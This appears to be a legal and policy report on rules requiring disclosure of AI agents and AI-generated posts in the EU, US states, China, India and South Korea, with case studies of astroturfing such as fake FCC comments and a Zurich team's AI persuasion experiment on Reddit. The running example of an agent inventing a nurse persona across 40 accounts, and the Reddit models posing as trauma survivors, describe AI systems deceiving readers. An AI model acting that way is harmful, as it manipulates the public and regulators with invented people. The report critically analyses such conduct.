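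Chan also thinks marking is feasible. A web request is structured text, so a provider could add a signed line stating that AI generated the request. The signature would let the recipient check who added the line and whether anyone had altered it. A platform could then filter or count AI activity. If the mark also carried a pseudonymous tag for the user, the platform could report abuse to the provider, which could stop that user.

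In paragraph 67 of its guidelines, the Commission says that marking exists to help people distinguish AI-generated content from other content, so the rule does not target material that people neither perceive nor are meant to interpret or act on. The Commission also treats the list of audio, image, video and text as exhaustive. The guidelines don't discuss likes, but on this reading a like is a browser action, because the agent produces the click, which nobody sees, and the platform's software produces the number under the post.

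The Commission has the stronger argument about the Act's wording. Chan's broad definition of an output would also cover the raw probabilities a model calculates for each next word, and he accepts that marking those would probably be useless. He therefore needs a test of usefulness to decide which outputs to mark, and his article doesn't contain one. His case is stronger on the Act's purpose, though. An operator buys or generates a thousand likes so that people will see the total and act on it, and it matters little that the clicks themselves were invisible.

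How much the exclusion matters depends on who would have complied. Chan concedes that removing such a mark can be as simple as deleting one line, and that a platform might receive the mark but not show it to users. He hopes recipients will demand signed labels and refuse interactions without them, as people might refuse phone calls that lack a label from a known contact. This seems less promising for likes, because human users don't sign their clicks and a platform that rejected unlabeled ones would reject nearly everybody. Marking would mainly have identified likes from ordinary customers of law-abiding vendors, who could still be a large group.

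### Labeling text on matters of public interest

Article 50(4) requires deployers to add a label that readers can see. For text, this applies when someone publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated writing to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission explains these conditions in paragraph 131. Text is published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, which covers a public social media post but not a small private chat group. It informs the public if it is meant to communicate "knowledge, opinions or facts". Matters of public interest include politics, public services, public health and consumer safety.

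The nurse's story about a bill that would close her hospital meets all three conditions. Whoever deploys the agent professionally must label the story as AI-generated. This requirement partly fills the gap left by consumer law, but readers would not learn from the label that the nurse doesn't exist or that a company paid for the campaign.

The Commission lists a company's advertisements and product descriptions among its examples of text that needs no label, provided they make no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The proviso strongly suggests, without saying outright, that every advertisement with a health claim needs a label. The Commission's examples of text that does need one include a lifestyle-website article comparing how various diets affect a disease.

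A deployer can omit the label if it meets two conditions. The first is human review or editorial control. Under paragraphs 134 to 136, somebody with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, including its facts. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies.

The second condition is that a person or organization takes editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Paragraph 138 adds that their identity and contact details should be public and easy to find. A newspaper can easily meet both conditions, but the supplement seller can't. An honest fact-checker would discover that the nurse never took the pills, and naming whoever is responsible would reveal the company behind the account. Human review also removes much of the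 benefit of having an agent run 40 accounts.

An AI-generated image can require a label even when text with the same content doesn't. The Act defines deep fakes as realistic AI-generated or AI-manipulated images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. The definition refers to "existing persons", but in paragraph 113 the Commission says it is enough that the person could plausibly exist. An AI-generated portrait of the nurse would therefore probably need a visible label, although a purely written description of her is not a deep fake. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional can carry a less intrusive disclosure. This exception doesn't cover, for example, a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product and only shows how it works, according to the Commission.

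### Exemptions, platforms and penalties

Individuals have no deployer duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Paragraph 19 applies this exemption to someone who posts deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity. Regular economic benefit makes the activity professional, so a person who earns commission from supplement videos has to comply. A volunteer who runs a dozen personas against a hospital bill out of conviction may be exempt, but a campaign group doing the same would have to comply. The provider of the volunteer's agent must still ensure that the agent discloses in conversation that it is an AI and marks its posts as AI-generated.

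The Act also excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A study like the one that placed AI accounts with made-up biographies on a Reddit forum might therefore fall outside Article 50, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

Social media platforms are not deployers when they merely carry other people's AI content. In paragraph 16 the Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, without requiring it under the AI Act. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, notes that marks added at generation are easy to remove, which makes the platforms' role more important. It identifies the Digital Services Act as the main relevant EU law. That law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from AI-generated content, and lists prominent marking of deceptive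 images, audio and video as one measure. That item doesn't mention text, which is what a commenting agent mostly produces.

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, its AI Office is responsible only in limited cases, such as when one company provides both the model and the system built on it. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain.

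The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. If the supplement seller had a turnover of €2 million, it could be fined at most €60,000, which might be less than it earned from a successful campaign.

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That extension applied only to Article 50(2), so older agents still had to disclose themselves in conversation from August. Under paragraph 154, the text rule also requires deployers to label text generated before 2 August if they publish it on or after that date.

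### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the marking and labeling rules. According to Faegre Drinker, it asks providers to apply multilayered machine-readable marking to AI output. It also asks deployers to label deep fakes and any public-interest text that has had no human review or editorial control (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, an announcement reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles). The Code therefore doesn't ask for visible labels on ordinary advertising copy.

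The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate. Authorities will focus on whether companies that sign the Code follow it, and may count that in their favor when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way. The Commission expects them to compare their own measures with the Code's and to answer more requests for information.

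The Code does not cover Article 50(1), so providers have only the guidelines to help them work out how an agent in a comment thread should disclose that it is an AI.

### Four acts of the supplement agent

Suppose the seller bought the agent from a vendor, runs it herself for readers in the EU, and has added a pillow to her range. The duties would probably fall as follows:

| What the agent does | Visible disclosure | Machine-readable mark |
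|---|---|---|
| Posts the nurse's story of recovering with the supplement | Seller must label it as AI-generated | Vendor |
| Answers a reader who asks whether the pills cause grogginess | Vendor must make the agent disclose that it is AI and acts for the seller; seller probably has to label the reply too | Vendor, unless the reply is only a word or so |
| Likes the seller's posts from all 40 accounts | None | None |
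| Posts a story about how soft the pillow is, and answers no one | None | Vendor |

The recovery story needs a label because it makes a health claim to the public. The seller could argue that one person's account of her own sleep is not a matter of public interest, but the story is meant to persuade other people that a supplement works. Article 50(1) probably doesn't apply until someone responds. This is less clear if the story ends by asking readers what has worked for them, because the Commission says in paragraph 30 that an interaction can begin with AI content that elicits a human response.

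Article 50(1) applies most clearly to the reply. The reply may also count as published text about health, since everyone in the thread can read it. In that case the vendor and the seller each have a duty, and one well-designed notice could probably satisfy both duties.

The agent's likes generally give the reader no response. If the agent likes a reader's own comment, the platform may notify that reader, which comes closer to a response, but a single click is hard to describe as a conversation. A challenge to the likes would have to rely on consumer law, such as the EU's ban on traders posing as consumers.

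The pillow story carries a mark that readers can find only with a detection tool. The seller would have to add a visible label if she illustrated the story with an AI-generated photo of the nurse, or if the nurse claimed that the pillow had cured her neck pain. If a reader asked where to buy one and the agent answered, the vendor's duty under Article 50(1) would apply to that exchange. Otherwise, the AI Act doesn't require a visible notice on the story, although EU consumer law still prohibits the seller from inventing the customer who tells it.

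## What do other countries' laws require, and where does free speech limit them?

The United States has no national law like Article 50 of the AI Act. Its closest equivalent is SB 1001, a 2018 California law. Several states have since passed narrower laws on advertisements and chatbots. China, India and South Korea have national labeling rules. American legislators have less freedom to require labels or disclosures because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people say things.

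### California's bot law

Since July 2019, SB 1001 has prohibited using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in California in order to make a sale or influence a vote. The supplement seller could contest most of the law's elements.

The first question is whether her accounts are bots. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 17940* (2024), an automated account is a bot if something other than a person produces "all or substantially all" of what it does and posts. Her 40 accounts fit if the agent runs them alone. They may not if she writes a third of the posts herself, or perhaps if she only approves each one. The law also defines "person" to include companies, so a company could argue that it is the person responsible for everything its agent posts. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the law with almost nothing to cover.

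California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only if the person using a bot intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity and does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of its message. A bot that poses as a human but gives only accurate information about a product may therefore be legal. A seller who planned the invented nurse meets both conditions, but intent is much harder to show if the agent came up with her on its own.

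The deception must also be meant to influence a commercial transaction or "a vote in an election". The law can apply if the nurse urges Californians to reject a ballot measure that would close her hospital, but probably not if she urges them to phone their legislators about a bill that would do the same, because no election is involved.

SB 1001 uses its threshold of 10 million monthly American visitors only to define an "online platform", according to the existing text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 410* (2025). The ban refers to communicating "online", which includes any public-facing website or app, so an agent posting on a small insomnia forum is probably covered. The threshold matters mainly for a separate clause that exempts the service providers of online platforms from the law's duties.

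Under SB 1001, anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that an account is a bot is not liable. The disclosure need not name the seller or mention related accounts, so forty accounts each labeled "I am a bot" would comply. Consumer law would still forbid the invented customers.

SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own and gives deceived readers no right to sue. Mondaq notes that regulators and plaintiffs might instead use California's unfair competition law, under which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. No public enforcement action under SB 1001 appears to be known after more than seven years.

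### The attempt to expand it

AB 410, introduced in 2025, would have removed most of these obstacles. It no longer required intent or a connection to a sale or vote. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure it identified itself as a bot on first contact with a person, answered truthfully when asked whether it was human, and did not try to mislead people about this. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The amended definition replaced "person" with "human being", which would have ended the argument about companies, and covered only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human.

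The bill didn't specify how a bot should identify itself when it "first communicates" through a public post. Any post could be the first that some readers see from the bot, so the operator would probably have needed a notice on every post.

The Assembly passed AB 410 in June 2025, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The bill almost certainly died when the two-year session ended on 31 August 2026. It isn't among the passed AI bills highlighted in the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), and the official summary of a chatbot law signed in September still describes the old rule against misleading people. California therefore doesn't generally require bots to identify themselves or to answer truthfully when asked.

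### Synthetic performers and chatbots

New York's law is narrower. Since 9 June 2026, a business that creates an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer, a computer-generated figure that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognizable as any particular real performer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) sets the penalty at $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If a court treated 40 videos of the nurse and her fellow personas as separate violations, the penalties would total $196,000.

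The law applies only if the business has actual knowledge that the performer is synthetic, which could be contested if an agent made the video unsupervised. Audio advertisements are exempt, and so are the media that carry the advertisements. The law doesn't cover the nurse's text posts because a written testimonial contains no performance. It is unclear whether a still portrait counts as one.

California's version, signed in September 2026, also covers synthetic voices. It requires wording close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted" (GovBuddy, *SB 1050*, 2026). The second phrase would tell people more than an ordinary "AI-generated" label, because it rules out that the nurse on screen is a real woman who used AI to edit her video. Viewers might still think she was retelling a real customer's story.

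Most state chatbot laws concern conversations between a company's chatbot and one user. The table shows where some of the main laws apply.

| Law | Public posts | One-to-one conversations |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Yes, if the bot deceives people to win a sale or an election vote | Yes, with the same limits |
| New York synthetic performer law | Visual or audiovisual advertisements | No |
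| California SB 1050 | Advertisements with a prominent synthetic face or voice | Not its target |
| California SB 243 | No | Companion chatbots, which must disclose that they are artificial |
| California AB 1609 | Not its target | Customer-service chatbots of companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Maine's 2025 chatbot law | Possibly, when a bot replies to a consumer | Yes, in trade, if a reasonable consumer could be misled |

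The supplement seller is far too small for AB 1609 to apply. SB 243 doesn't apply either, because it excludes chatbots used only for customer service or business purposes, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Another 2026 California law, SB 1000, requires smaller providers to embed hidden disclosures in AI-generated content too. It removes the earlier threshold of a million monthly users and puts less emphasis on visible labels, according to *California Legislation* (2026) by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

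### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override, or pre-empt, all of these state rules, but so far it has not. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the FTC to explain how its powers might displace some of them, and in July 2026 the FTC published a draft statement for comment. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) says the order concerned state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". A law requiring a notice that an account is automated is hard to describe that way, because the notice adds a true fact. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also disputes that the FTC can pre-empt state laws that Congress has left in place, and has urged the agency to withdraw the statement (EFF, 2026).

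The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for deployers and users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of its sponsors now also wants to preserve stricter state laws. As written, the bill would probably leave bot and advertising disclosure laws alone. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January, so the wording could change again.

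### China, India and South Korea

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. The measures require providers to put visible labels on output that could confuse the public, including chatbot text and synthetic voices and faces. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata containing the provider's name or code and an identifying number for the content.

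Platforms have to check for these labels, which the EU's AI Act only encourages them to preserve. Under Article 6, the notice that a platform adds depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells readers that it is.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform says that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected.

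Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A provider can supply output without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labeling it, but the provider must then keep records for at least six months. A short comment typed into a website has no file to carry metadata, so a platform would usually have to rely on the operator's honesty or its own detection software. Regulators have run campaigns against unlabeled content.

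Since February 2026, China has required live-stream sellers who use AI-generated presenters to keep telling viewers that the presenters are artificial. In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, proposed requiring prominent labels for digital humans more generally. Chinese platforms must also verify their users' real identities, so the authorities can find out who registered an account even though readers may see only a pseudonym.

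India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Companies whose tools create realistic synthetic audio, images or video must label the output prominently and, where technically feasible, attach lasting metadata. Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers by technical means, and label those that are. The definition of synthetic content omits text, so AI-written posts don't need a label.

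South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that they use AI and to label the output, with clearer notice for realistic deepfakes. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. These duties fall on AI businesses, not on customers who use their tools. A supplement seller who subscribes to an AI agent would probably count as a customer, whereas in the EU she would be a deployer with her own duties. In December 2025 the government announced plans to fill part of this gap by requiring people who post AI-generated advertisements to label them.

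### The free-speech objection

The constitutional case against a general bot-labeling law has four premises: a bot's posts are a person's speech, people may speak anonymously, the government generally can't force speakers to add a message, and a label can expose or silence the person behind the account.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in a letter about the bill AB 410 that humans code even sophisticated chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* replies that nobody writes the rules by which a language model chooses its words. It cites Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that technology may weaken the connection between a system's output and a human's right to speak. On this view, an agent's posts have less constitutional protection the more the agent decides for itself.

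That reply works better for a chatbot with no particular message than for a persuasive agent. An operator who tells an agent to "turn people against this bill" has chosen a political position, even if the agent writes every sentence. The staff also quoted Eugene Volokh and his co-authors as writing that AI programs "have no self to express". But *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), their article, argues that the First Amendment probably protects AI output because of the rights of the people who make the programs, use them and read the results.

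The leading case on anonymity is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax, and Ohio fined her $100 because some of them did not carry her name and address. She had written the leaflets herself, but the unsigned ones claimed to express the views of "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The Supreme Court ruled for her, holding that people may publish political arguments anonymously. The ruling therefore protected a person who had made her own views look a little like a group's, which makes an outright ban on political astroturfing harder to defend.

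A bot label, however, discloses the use of software without revealing anybody's name. *McIntyre* is a much bigger problem for a duty to name the principal, such as the one the European Commission's guidelines impose on agents. The case also concerned a person who withheld her name rather than one who invented 40 other people. The First Amendment protects some deliberate lies, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), but gives much less protection to lies told to obtain money.

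US courts distrust compelled speech because a forced statement changes the speaker's message. If a law compels political speech, the state must usually prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a test called strict scrutiny. Advertisers have less protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. Under that standard, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

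The burden a disclosure rule imposes can decide whether it survives a free speech challenge. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California rule that required unlicensed pregnancy centers to include a 29-word notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. On a billboard with a two-word message, the notice could have obscured the message. A one-word "bot" label is a much smaller burden, but it is controversial if the account holder says she is human.

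*Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), by Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, argues that enforcing a bot disclosure law could do more harm than the label itself. An anonymous activist accused of being an undisclosed bot can most easily prove otherwise by revealing who she is, so even a law that doesn't require names can unmask people. Opponents could also report real people in large numbers to get their accounts labeled or removed. Lamo and Calo add that some bots are art or satire and would lose their point if they had to be labeled as bots. They would rather see legislators target particular harms than bots as a class.

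These dangers depend heavily on who enforces the law and how. They are greatest if platforms must act on users' complaints, as an early version of SB 1001 would have required, and smaller if a prosecutor must first produce evidence against the operator, such as logs or payments. A court could also let an accused person prove she is human without making her name public. The objection about art is harder to answer, but it applies mainly to duties that cover all bots.

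California committee staff defended AB 410 by quoting a 2018 appeals court's statement that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. That case, *Citizens United v. Schneiderman*, concerned charities reporting their donors to New York. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a similar requirement in California, so the quotation is weak support for requiring bots to be labeled.

### How courts have treated election deepfake laws

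No court appears to have ruled on whether a bot disclosure law is constitutional. The closest recent rulings concern AB 2839, a California law against deceptive election videos, images and audio. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged it after Governor Gavin Newsom criticized his video of Kamala Harris, which used an AI-generated voice. AB 2839 allowed satirists to publish such videos only with a prominent disclaimer.

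Judge John Mendez struck down California's law on election deepfakes in August 2025. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and that California has a compelling interest in preventing this. But the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished falsehoods that could harm a candidate and not those that could help one. It also let almost any recipient sue, even if unharmed. Mendez thought California could have used narrower rules, for example against false information about when and where to vote, or relied on fact-checking and counter-speech.

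The judge also rejected the disclaimer. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, written by Kohls's lawyers, the required text was too big to fit on his videos, and the judge found that it would "kill the joke" and impose an undue burden.

A bot label could avoid several of these defects because it can be short and apply equally to praise and criticism. Counter-speech is also a less convincing alternative here, because fact-checkers can establish what Kamala Harris said more easily than who runs an account that claims to belong to an unknown nurse. But requiring a label on political posts would still compel political speech, and the state would have to show that less restrictive measures had failed or would fail.

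Mendez also blocked a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to act on deceptive election content. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) is based on a different legal ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the plaintiffs filed their answering brief in March 2026.

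Minnesota's law against election deepfakes is still in force. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend it while Kohls's separate challenge continues, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The ruling does not settle whether the law is constitutional, so it offers legislators only modest encouragement.

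### Duties most likely to survive

Bans on deceiving buyers are the least likely to be struck down, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. The government can stop the supplement seller from inventing customers without having to defend a labeling requirement.

California's SB 1050 and the New York law both require advertisers to include short factual notices in advertisements. California's legislators wrote SB 1050 with *Zauderer* in mind, declaring that they intended a "purely factual commercial disclosure". SB 1050 requires a platform to remove an advertisement only after a court order, which should reduce the risk of a conflict with Section 230. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a judge refused to block a California law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and that xAI has appealed.

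A duty to answer truthfully when someone asks "are you a bot?" is probably easier to defend than a duty to label every post, because it leaves the original message unchanged and applies only when a reader asks. It would still compel speech, and unless the law treated silence as a violation, an operator could try to avoid the duty by having the agent ignore the question.

Election rules are less secure but have some support. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld requirements that certain election advertisements identify who paid for them. A state could probably apply the same requirement to an agent that publishes paid election advertisements. The part of SB 1001 that covers votes is more vulnerable because it extends beyond paid advertising, though it is narrower than AB 2839 because it applies only to deliberate deception.

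A duty to label every automated account that discusses public affairs is the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge. It would cover both a company that secretly uses a fictional nurse to oppose a hospital bill and a volunteer who openly opposes the same bill and uses an agent because she writes poorly in English. A law limited to invented people who claim personal experience would not cover the volunteer. It would still have to satisfy *Alvarez*, and the state would need to show what harm the nurse's false story causes when nobody buys anything.

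## What do past astroturfing cases show about hidden persuasion?

Fake comments to regulators are the best-documented example of a false story doing harm even though nobody buys anything. Many public agencies must ask for the public's views before they make a rule, and a company that wants a particular result can secretly submit comments that appear to come from the public. The largest known case predates language-model agents.

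### Net neutrality and the borrowed names

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them, or charging for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

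About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign by Broadband for America, an industry group whose website listed AT&T and Comcast as members. The group spent $4.2 million, or roughly 50 cents per comment. Its organizers wrote in internal documents that they wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favor of net neutrality under made-up names, and investigators never found out who sent another 1.6 million.

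The industry campaign faked people's consent. Broadband for America paid for lead generators, firms that collect consumers' contact details, to recruit real supporters with advertisements and prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of the firms made up the responses. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces one chain of contractors from the industry group through a political consultancy and another company to LCX Digital, a small Californian advertising firm. LCX said that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to have comments filed in their names, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records that hackers stole and dumped online in 2016, and had taken most of the others from an earlier comment campaign.

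Before the FCC voted, reporters called people whose names were on the comments. CNN (2017) found people in California and Colorado who denied submitting a comment filed in identical words more than 800,000 times. It also found only one leaked database, from the company River City Media, that held all of these people's details.

Data scientist Jeff Kao found a better-disguised batch of comments, in which someone had used a mail merge to swap synonyms in a template so that each comment looked individually written. Kao explained in a HackerNoon post that he caught them by grouping comments by meaning. Matching strings of words would probably have missed them. Counting duplicates would not have been enough either, because more than 17 million comments were copies or near-copies, and many of those came from legitimate campaigns that give supporters a standard letter, as Fortune (2017) reported.

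Kao could show that about 1.3 million comments came from a template, but not who had sent them. Jeremy Singer-Vine, then the data editor of BuzzFeed News's investigative unit, learned more by examining the email addresses instead of the wording. He told the Center for Public Integrity that in one group of 1.9 million comments, 94% of the addresses belonged to victims of a single data breach. One account uploaded the whole group, which included many of the comments Kao had identified. BuzzFeed News then used court records, business filings and dozens of interviews to connect the comments to LCX and a second firm, Media Bridge. The Attorney General's office, which could obtain the industry's internal documents, confirmed the link to Broadband for America in 2021, more than three years after the FCC repealed the rules.

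Six of the contractors paid about $5 million in total. Three settled in 2021 for $4.4 million and three in 2023 for $615,000, according to Insurance Journal's *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC* (2023). Lead ID, which fabricated responses for 1.5 million consumers in the FCC proceeding and more than half a million in other campaigns, paid $30,000, or about a cent and a half per fabricated response. The broadband companies paid nothing, because the Attorney General's office found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law. However, the office found that the campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role.

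### Devumi and the sale of followers

Devumi, a Florida company, sold the appearance of popularity rather than opinions. According to the FTC complaint, it filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers, over 4,000 for YouTube subscribers and 32,000 for YouTube views. Its customers included would-be influencers hoping to be hired and musicians who wanted their songs to look popular. Devumi reportedly had at least 3.5 million automated accounts, thousands of which used real people's personal details, according to Paul, Weiss' *Social Media Bot Company Devumi LLC Reaches $2.5 Million Settlement with FTC* (2019).

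*The New York Times* exposed Devumi in January 2018, using business and court records and tracking down people whose profiles its bots had copied. The company closed that year. It agreed to pay New York $50,000, and in 2019 the FTC won a $2.5 million judgment against its owner, German Calas, who had to pay only $250,000 of it. This was the agency's first case over fake indicators of influence. Devumi had taken in around $15 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Selling Likes And Followers Has Been Ruled Illegal By the FTC*, so the two payments came to about 2% of its revenue.

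Neither settlement penalized the people who bought the followers. The Consumer Review Rule now prohibits some of these purchases.

### The Reddit experiment

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. Someone whose mind changes awards the successful commenter a "delta", so researchers have a public record of who persuaded whom.

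From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). Neither the moderators nor the members knew, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

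The researchers compared three kinds of reply. For the first, a language model received only the post it was answering. For the second, it also received another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. The third came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas. Team members read each comment before it was posted, so these accounts were not fully autonomous agents, although the models wrote the arguments.

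The models also invented life stories. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one persona claimed to have survived a sexual assault, another to counsel trauma victims, and a third to be a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement. Like the night-shift nurse's insomnia, these claims gave the personas apparent firsthand knowledge of their subject. A member who doubted an argument about sexual assault might well have deferred to someone who seemed to have survived one.

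According to the team's draft paper, personalized replies won deltas 18% of the time, replies based only on the post 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The widely repeated claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, reported by PC Gamer among others, comes from these figures.

That claim is weaker than it sounds. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters. Human members choose which posts to answer, and many of them probably want to ask a question or make a joke rather than win a delta. A delta shows only what somebody was willing to say in public that day, not whether the new opinion lasted. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from good arguments and how much from invented experience. The near-tie between the first two kinds of reply does suggest that profiling each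 reader added very little.

The researchers revealed the experiment themselves. According to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they emailed the moderators after finishing it, admitted breaking the rules and argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They wrote in their draft that no member had ever raised concerns that AI might be writing the comments. The team had an interest in saying so, but the moderators, who run a strict forum, were evidently surprised too.

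The moderators told their members about the study in late April 2025, calling it "psychological manipulation", and complained to the university. They said that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the team had switched to personalized ones without consulting the commission again. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university also told the moderators at first that stopping publication would be out of proportion to the harm.

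Reddit then announced "formal legal demands" against the researchers, and they decided not to publish. The results are therefore available only in a draft, which is a poor basis for the confidence with which people on all sides cite them. Because of the deception, the team received a warning and lost a paper, and everyone else lost a properly reviewed measurement of something that commercial operators can measure privately whenever they like.

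### Emails to an air-quality regulator

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. A spokesperson called the number unusually high. The board rejected the rules seven to five, according to Canary Media.

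The *Los Angeles Times* traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The newspaper used public records requests, and the district's staff corroborated its findings, according to the version republished by Government Technology. The campaign was easy to trace further because Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant with ties to industry, had taken credit for it.

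It is harder to say what was fake. If a resident who opposes the rules asks software to help her write to the board, the email expresses her view, and the AI is only a drafting tool. If she never agreed to send anything, the email is like the net neutrality comments filed under people's names without their consent, only better written. Environmental and public health groups have asked state and local officials to investigate which happened. Someone has to ask the people named as senders, because a language model can write equally individual emails whether or not they agreed.

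There is also no proof that the emails changed the result. Board members may have had other reasons to vote no, but the vote was seven to five, so the emails would have needed to sway only a few of them to change the outcome.

### The vape consultation

In October 2026 Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study in *Tobacco Control* about a 2023 British government consultation on smoking and youth vaping. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, bots sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%.

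The department itself had announced that number in the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), but it attracted little notice in such a long document. Maani and Gilmore used a freedom of information request to find out how the bots had responded. Almost all had targeted a single proposal, to restrict disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose restrictions, but 79.6% of the 27,921 responses it accepted as valid were in favor.

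There is little reason to think that the senders used a language model, although press coverage has treated this as an AI story and *The Guardian* described them as AI bots. The study does not identify the technology they used. The bots left all 27 of the consultation form's written comment boxes blank. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of the 90,835 responses contained answers to just three multiple-choice questions, which a short script could have filled in at any time in the past 20 years.

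Since there was no text to read, the department identified the bots by their behavior. Their answers didn't follow the path a person would have taken when filling in the form by hand. Many were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses. This evidence is persuasive, but outsiders can't check it because the department refused to release the technical data, citing exemptions in the freedom of information law. Maani and Gilmore therefore had to take its classification on trust.

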